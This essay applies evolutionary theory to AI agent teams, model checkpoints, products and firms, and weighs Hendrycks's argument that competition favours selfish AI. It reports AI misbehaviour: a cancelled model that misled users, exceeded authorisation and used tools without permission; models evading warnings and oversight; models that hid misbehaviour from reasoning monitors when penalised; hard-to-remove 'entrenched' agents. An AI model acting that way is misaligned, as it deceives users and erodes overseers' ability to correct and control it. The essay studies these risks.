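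Even an exact copy of the files doesn't guarantee a similar team. A roster also lists people, whom nobody can copy. The model may change too, as it did when OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version during the effort. And the files don't contain habits the agents developed along the way, unless someone wrote them down. Carlini left most decisions to the agents, so a copy of his setup would reproduce the team as it was on its first day.

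Copying the shared memory as well would preserve some of those habits. When Carlini's agents got stuck, they often kept notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks, and a forked team could start with all of these. The first copy would again be exact, but each team would go on editing its notes, so fidelity over several generations would depend on what the agents kept. Many notes would also be useless on a different project, and only some of the rest describe traits of the group. A warning that a certain approach fails would help a single agent just as much, whereas a note assigning the documentation to one agent is useful only to a team.

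Skill files, which Sacra describes as packages of reusable instructions and scripts, spread more widely. In Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, the heads of Anthropic's developer platform say they give skills to the whole industry, so a team can get one from a stranger. Bacteria similarly pass plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, to unrelated neighbours. A skill that every team promptly installs spreads well but doesn't help one line of teams outgrow another. The same is true of a change that a firm merges into all its teams.

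Developers can also train the next model on a group's transcripts. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had groups of five instances debate a problem over several rounds, reading one another's reasoning. They selected reasoning that led to the right answer, especially where an agent had corrected a mistake after criticism, and trained a single model on it. Its performance improved by 4.8% overall, leaving it only slightly behind the debating group. The average gain was 4–6% on the kind of problem used in training and 1–3% on other kinds.

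The trained model got better at breaking a problem into steps and checking its own work. It didn't inherit the debate, because the method deliberately leaves out the agents' roles and the structure of their exchanges. So a trait of the group became a trait of a member, which is nearly the reverse of an evolutionary transition. The trait may never have depended much on the group's structure, since Luo and colleagues cite evidence that removing or disturbing that structure in such groups lowers their performance only slightly.

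Training might also pass on a team's organisation. Ants inherit much of what they need to take their places in a colony, and if a model were trained on the transcripts of a well-run team, its instances might divide labour the same way when working together. But like any trait that comes from the weights, this organisation could differ between teams only if they ran different checkpoints. And if the developer pooled transcripts from hundreds of teams, no single team would be the parent.

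### A case that would pass

Suppose a company runs 60 teams of ten agents that maintain software for its customers. All the agents run from the same frozen checkpoint. Each team can amend its own file of working rules, which sets out its members' roles and how they hand work to one another. In 30 of the teams, a second agent checks every change to the software, while the other 30 make changes without a check.

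The company assigns jobs to the teams at random. At the end of the month, it forks the 20 teams with the best results and deletes the 20 with the worst. A fork gets its parent's rules, including any amendments. Nobody copies agents one at a time or moves rules from one team to another.

| | Teams that check changes | Teams that don't |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the month | 30 | 30 |
| Forked | 14 | 6 |
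| Deleted | 6 | 14 |
| Next month, if every fork keeps its parent's rule | 38 | 22 |
| Next month, if two of the 14 forks drop the checking rule | 36 | 24 |

Checking spreads from 50% of the teams to 63%, or to 60% if copying is less faithful. The teams vary, the variation affects how many forks they produce, and the forks resemble their parents, so the teams meet Lewontin's conditions. A team succeeds by founding new teams, as MLS2 requires, and the trait belongs to the team. Each team would therefore be a Darwinian individual by Godfrey-Smith's permissive standard.

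If the teams couldn't amend their rules, evolution would stop once every team checked its changes. Most amendments would probably have no effect or do harm. But one team might start checking only the riskiest changes and save a lot of time, and its forks might find better ways to judge which changes are risky. Over many months, selection could build an organisation that nobody at the company had designed.

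One could object that only the file of rules reproduces, and that a team is just the result of running the file. But much the same is true of an animal and its genome. The file is the replicator and the team is the interactor, and in this example a file leaves copies only when its team does well. The objection would be stronger if other companies copied a file because it was clearly written, since the file could then spread regardless of what its team had achieved.

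### How close is current practice?

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) comes close in its aims to making a group of agents a Darwinian individual. It presents a system that treats the group as the fundamental unit of evolution. In each round, two parent agents pool their records, including past changes to their code and logs of tasks they failed. Each parent then uses the pool to write a modified version of itself, and the two children form the offspring group. The system solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software-repair problems, compared with 56.7% for a system that evolved a similar number of agents without sharing records.

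However, the program that picks the parents doesn't assess groups. It scores every agent in an archive by the formula

score = performance × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the tasks that an agent solves differ from those that the most similar agents solve. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35, so it beats one that solves 60% and has a novelty of 0.25, which scores 0.30. The two agents with the highest scores become the next parents, even if they come from different groups. If one child is excellent and its partner is mediocre, the program can take the first and leave the second behind. Each group therefore lasts for one round, and selection acts on single agents that share what they have learned. To select groups, the program would have to score each pair by what it achieved together, and copy both members together.

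Cost probably doesn't stop developers from running something like the 60 teams. Sixty teams as expensive as Carlini's would cost about $1.2 million for a two-week generation, and OpenAI seems to have spent more than that on one problem. New models would make the teams harder to compare, though. On Carlini's task, Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's compiler could build Linux. A company would therefore have to upgrade all its teams at once, or it might credit a team's organisation with gains that came from a newer model.

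Current practice lacks a population of rival teams that reproduce as teams, and developers have a good reason not to create one. Weng and colleagues see an advantage in AI agents' ability to combine their skills "without the constraints of reproduction or lineage". OpenAI similarly used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the proof. If a company kept its teams apart so that each succeeded or failed by its own organisation, it would lose discoveries that the teams could have shared. Keeping them apart would be worthwhile mainly when the parts of a good organisation work only in combination, like the writer and the checker who knows the writer's shorthand, because a rival team that copied only one part would gain nothing.

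## Does the market select instances, checkpoints, products or firms?

Companies have little reason to make their own teams of agents compete for survival, but the companies themselves compete with one another. Customers choose among rival AI services, and their choices affect which models firms run and build on, and which firms can afford to train more. We could call this market selection, but we would still have to find out whether it acts on running copies, sets of weights, products or companies.

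### What can succeed or fail?

| Level | What varies | What can pass to a successor | What ends it | Who decides | Usual time to a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Task and context | Usually nothing | The end of its task | Users, and the software that assigns work | Minutes to hours |
| Checkpoint | Weights | Weights, or behaviour through distillation | Deletion of every copy | The developer, and anyone else who has the file | Weeks to months |
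| Product | Model, price and features | Name and design | Withdrawal from sale | The firm, which has to consider its customers | Years |
| Firm | Staff, methods and property | Some of its methods | Closure or takeover | Customers, investors, courts and governments | Years to decades |

Replacing one instance with another doesn't start a new generation, because the new instance doesn't descend from the old one. The number of instances mostly follows demand, which depends partly on price. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI charges developers $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-6.1 Sol and $10 for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol in its work and coding tools but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so it had no instances there even if users would have preferred it.

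An instance's lifespan is also a poor measure of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which Astra took about 40 minutes per computer task and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. Astra also scored higher, so the better-performing instances had shorter lifespans.

Checkpoints can have offspring, and the developer usually decides whether they do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because many people complained. Users couldn't have run GPT-4o themselves, because OpenAI hadn't published the weights.

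Once a firm publishes a model's weights, other firms can also decide what to do with them. In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on answers generated by its own model, R1. The new checkpoints started from Alibaba's or Meta's weights but got much of their reasoning style from R1. Distillation let R1's behaviour spread into model families to which it had no other connection.

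Products often outlast the models behind them. ChatGPT has kept its name since 2022, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, had a successor after 75 days. Firms also choose names separately from weights. *GPT 6*, a compilation of news about OpenAI's models, includes a pre-launch report that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to call Astra GPT 6 or something like GPT 5.7. In ChatGPT, Astra runs behind an option called GPT-6 Pro, so customers may know the same model by two names.

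### A failed product with a surviving base model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model was less lazy but didn't stay closely enough within what users had authorised or communicate well enough about what it had done. It also used outside tools and services without asking permission, as Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

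OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests because of how it behaved, even though it did better than earlier models on complex tasks that it had to complete without help. Customers did not make this decision, though OpenAI presumably considered how they and governments would react to a release.

The product had failed, but OpenAI kept the base model, the checkpoint produced by the first and most general stage of training. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI plans to make future GPT-6 models from the same base. Those models would be siblings of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than its offspring. The base model may therefore leave many descendants even if GPT-6.1 Astra leaves none. GPT-6.1 Astra would have descendants only if OpenAI trained a later model from its finished weights or on its outputs.

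This affects what later models inherit. GPT-6.1 Astra's siblings may not share its tendency to mislead users if that tendency arose late in training, but if it was already in the base model, cancelling one product didn't remove it from the lineage. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra was built on the same base model, that model had one product cancelled and another released within about seven weeks.

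### A name that outlives its models

OpenAI's cheaper line, Sol, shows the reverse. GPT-6 Sol appeared in the week before Gangwar's article of 29 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed soon after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November at the same price as its predecessor. Customers could keep using Sol while OpenAI released three models under that name in about eight weeks.

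The models behaved quite differently. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results for the first two. GPT-6 Sol failed 17.4% of a set of difficult safety tests for computer use, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3%. GPT-6 Sol tried to get around a warning in 64.4% of cases, compared with 23.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Differences this large suggest that OpenAI changed the weights, though changes in the software around the models might explain some of them.

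The product Sol survived the whole period, but the checkpoint GPT-6 Sol had a replacement within weeks. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol from that checkpoint, the checkpoint left at least one descendant. If OpenAI went back to an earlier checkpoint, GPT-6 Sol may have left none, and customers who saw the new model as its successor were relying on the shared product name.

Version numbers don't show which of these happened. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train", meaning OpenAI had repeated the first stage of training. A model whose version number changes only slightly can therefore have weights trained from scratch, and a product line may contain several lines of descent.

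### Success by association

In the earlier examples, an AI team could appear to succeed as a unit merely because it had good members. Markets also produce such cross-level by-products, which can run from lower levels to higher ones or from higher to lower.

Web browsers are an older example. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, since some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. Its popularity came partly from Microsoft's power, so it was poor evidence that people liked the browser's features. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft outlasted its old product, and technology from a rival's browser spread under Microsoft's name.

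Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose two firms each handle half of all conversations with chat assistants, and only firm A's model ends every answer with a question. Firm A then persuades a phone manufacturer to install its assistant on every phone, and its share rises to 70%. The habit spreads from 50% to 70% of conversations even if most users find it annoying. If rivals later imitate firm A's model because it seems successful, or train on its transcripts, the habit will also spread to models from firms that never had the phone contract.

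A popular model can also help a badly run firm grow. Suppose firm B wastes a third of its computing power and takes a month to answer complaints, but has the only model that can read doctors' handwriting. Hospitals buy the model, so the firm grows and teaches 500 new employees its bad habits. These habits spread even though they don't help the firm. The firm might not keep this advantage, because a competitor could distil the model and offer hospitals the same skill with better service.

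The statistical methods for detecting by-products among teams need many groups, and a market may have only a few large AI firms. Open-weight models allow a better comparison, because several firms can sell access to the same weights. If a model does well at every firm that sells it, its own traits are probably responsible, but if it does well at one firm and badly at another, differences in the firms' prices, service or reputation are a more likely explanation.

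### Do firms leave descendants?

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's routines play a role like that of genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as hiring staff, setting prices or choosing research projects. Routines differ between firms and persist because employees teach them to newcomers. A firm with profitable routines can expand, so its routines come to govern more of the industry. A struggling firm may look for new routines and keep those that work, which is why Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian.

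This explains how routines can spread even if no firm ever has offspring, but it doesn't make the firm itself a Darwinian individual. A company that doubles in size has grown, like Janzen's dandelion clone, but hasn't reproduced. It has done very well under MLS1, which counts the offices or employees that follow its routines, but it may score zero under MLS2, which counts the new firms it has founded. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey likewise objects that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce.

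Some firms do inherit methods from other firms. Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and people who start a firm bring some of their old employer's methods with them. However, founders who left over a disagreement will change other methods on purpose, which lowers the fidelity of heredity. Franchises copy their parent more faithfully, since each new restaurant follows the same manual. But the restaurants usually also get the same updates, so by the earlier test for forks they are parts of one large business.

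Rainey suggests that AI could remove this obstacle. If a business encoded its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The new organisation would inherit traits from the old one, and competition could begin to select among combinations of business and AI.

For example, an accountancy firm's AI system might contain its rules for setting prices, its course for new staff and its procedure for checking accounts. Someone uses a copy of the system to start a firm in another city and hires 20 people. The new firm improves the checking procedure, attracts more clients as a result, and starts three more firms that use the improved version. If its rivals start fewer, the firms themselves would meet Lewontin's conditions.

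Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. He compares the possible outcome with the origin of complex cells, in which one of two ancient microbes became the mitochondrion, which now supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. Creating AI wouldn't guarantee people the controlling position, because selection on the combination wouldn't depend on where its parts came from.

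Copying the AI may not be enough to copy the business, though. The software doesn't come with a good reputation, a professional licence or experienced employees who know when to ignore the rules. And if the accountancy firm sold its system to every competitor, no line of firms would gain an advantage from it, as with a skill file that every team installs.

A system could even spread at the expense of the firms that use it. Elsewhere in his paper, Rainey discusses transmissible cancers, which began as cells of a dog or a Tasmanian devil and now pass from animal to animal as independent lineages. Similarly, a management system that was bad at managing but very good at persuading managers to install it would be a successful Darwinian individual.

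### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Behaviour counts as selfish here if it helps an AI to spread, often at the expense of others, even without a selfish motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs, for example, needn't understand that this will help it to have more of its own.

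To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses a version of Lewontin's conditions with "retention" in place of heredity. Retention requires only that new AIs resemble earlier ones in some way, so it can happen without anything reproducing, for example when developers reuse a design or one AI imitates another.

Selfishness then spreads through competition. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Companies that refuse to use such agents lose business, and others copy the design. Companies also check their agents' work less over time, because checking is slow and months may pass without a serious mistake. Hendrycks expects similar pressure to favour agents that only appear useful, acquire power or are difficult to switch off.

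He thinks competition has already reduced safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems that learned from data could do much more, but their developers understood them less well and discovered some of their abilities only after releasing them.

### At which level must selection act?

In Hendrycks's argument, the competitors are mostly companies and armed forces, but the things that spread are kinds of agent. He defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. His argument therefore depends on selection acting on agent designs, which today means checkpoints together with the instructions and software around them. The objection that firms seldom reproduce doesn't weaken his case, because a firm that grows will run more copies of its agent, and a rival that imitates the agent will spread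 the design further.

Whether competition between firms favours a selfish trait depends on whom the trait harms. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may harm the public but help its firm, so that competition favours it. An agent that is hard to switch off may harm its firm too. Competition between firms then works against the agent, which can spread only if its advantage in avoiding replacement is large enough to outweigh this.

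Suppose 200 firms of equal size each use one agent, and 100 of these agents have an "entrenched" design that is hard to remove. During the year, the firms replace 20 of the entrenched agents and 50 of the 100 ordinary ones. Half of the replacements in each group are entrenched and half are ordinary. There are now 115 entrenched agents, or 57.5% of the total. But the firms that started with an entrenched agent grow by 5%, while the others grow by 10%. If each agent's work is proportional to the size of its firm, entrenched agents do 56.7% of the work at the end of the year.

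The design has spread even though it is bad for its users. With these replacement rates, its share would have grown that year even if the firms that started with it had shrunk by 30%. If firms had replaced half of the agents of each kind, its share would have fallen. Hendrycks's worry about agents that preserve themselves is therefore most serious where customers find it expensive to switch agents, and less serious where they can move their records and switch in an afternoon.

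### Objections and later replies

Some of the conclusion follows from a broad definition of selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts as selfish both an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers to improve efficiency and AIs that help build a system so complicated that only AIs can run it. If displacing people is enough to make an AI selfish, commercially successful AIs will often be selfish. The claim that they will also deceive people or resist control is much stronger and needs separate evidence.

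Hendrycks also says that the Price equation formally justifies the three conditions. But the equation holds even when a population changes only by chance, so it can't show that selection will outweigh the deliberate breeding that Boudry expects to keep AI docile.

The speed of evolution is another difficulty. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. If each generation took 75 days, the time between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, only about 390 would pass in 80 years. Evolution could be much faster if AIs designed and tested their own successors. But customers couldn't try a new generation every few minutes, so something other than the market would do most of the selecting.

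The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI discarded GPT-6.1 Astra, a capable model, because it misled users and exceeded its instructions, the kinds of traits that Hendrycks expects competition to favour. But GPT-6.1 Sol was both more capable and better behaved than the model it replaced, so a developer needn't always sacrifice safety for performance. When OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards it adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

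However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI has warned that Astra can sometimes evade human oversight. GPT-6.1 Sol still tried to get around warnings in nearly a quarter of cases. The cancellation also came during unusual scrutiny, after several AI systems had breached safeguards and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Hendrycks had accepted that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. Better evidence against his argument would be a firm that kept rejecting deceptive but profitable models after public attention had faded and while its rivals were selling them.

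Such a firm could also be selecting for models that pass its tests without being honest. Harris showed that this can happen when deception adds to a model's fitness. In Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty has to be strong enough to discourage AIs from serving only themselves, but if it is too strong, evading the evaluators or merely appearing to comply becomes the better strategy. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models went on misbehaving but stopped revealing it.

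In response to the idea that selection favours selfish AI, Lo and Zhao argue that the outcome depends on which AI lineages people reward. A lineage gains no advantage over its rivals by making people in general richer or healthier, because those people may then spend their money on any lineage. Helpfulness spreads only if people favour the lineages that helped them. Restrictions on selfish AIs can have the same effect for a time, but the improvement fades after people lift the restrictions unless something else keeps rewarding helpful behaviour.

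Finding out which AIs deserve the reward takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, even a private benefit may not be enough to get people to do the work unless many others already do it. For example, a hospital that pays for a thorough audit before choosing a model bears the whole cost, but other hospitals also get better models if developers respond to the audit. Hospitals would have more reason to carry out such audits if a buyers' association or a regulator split the cost among them.
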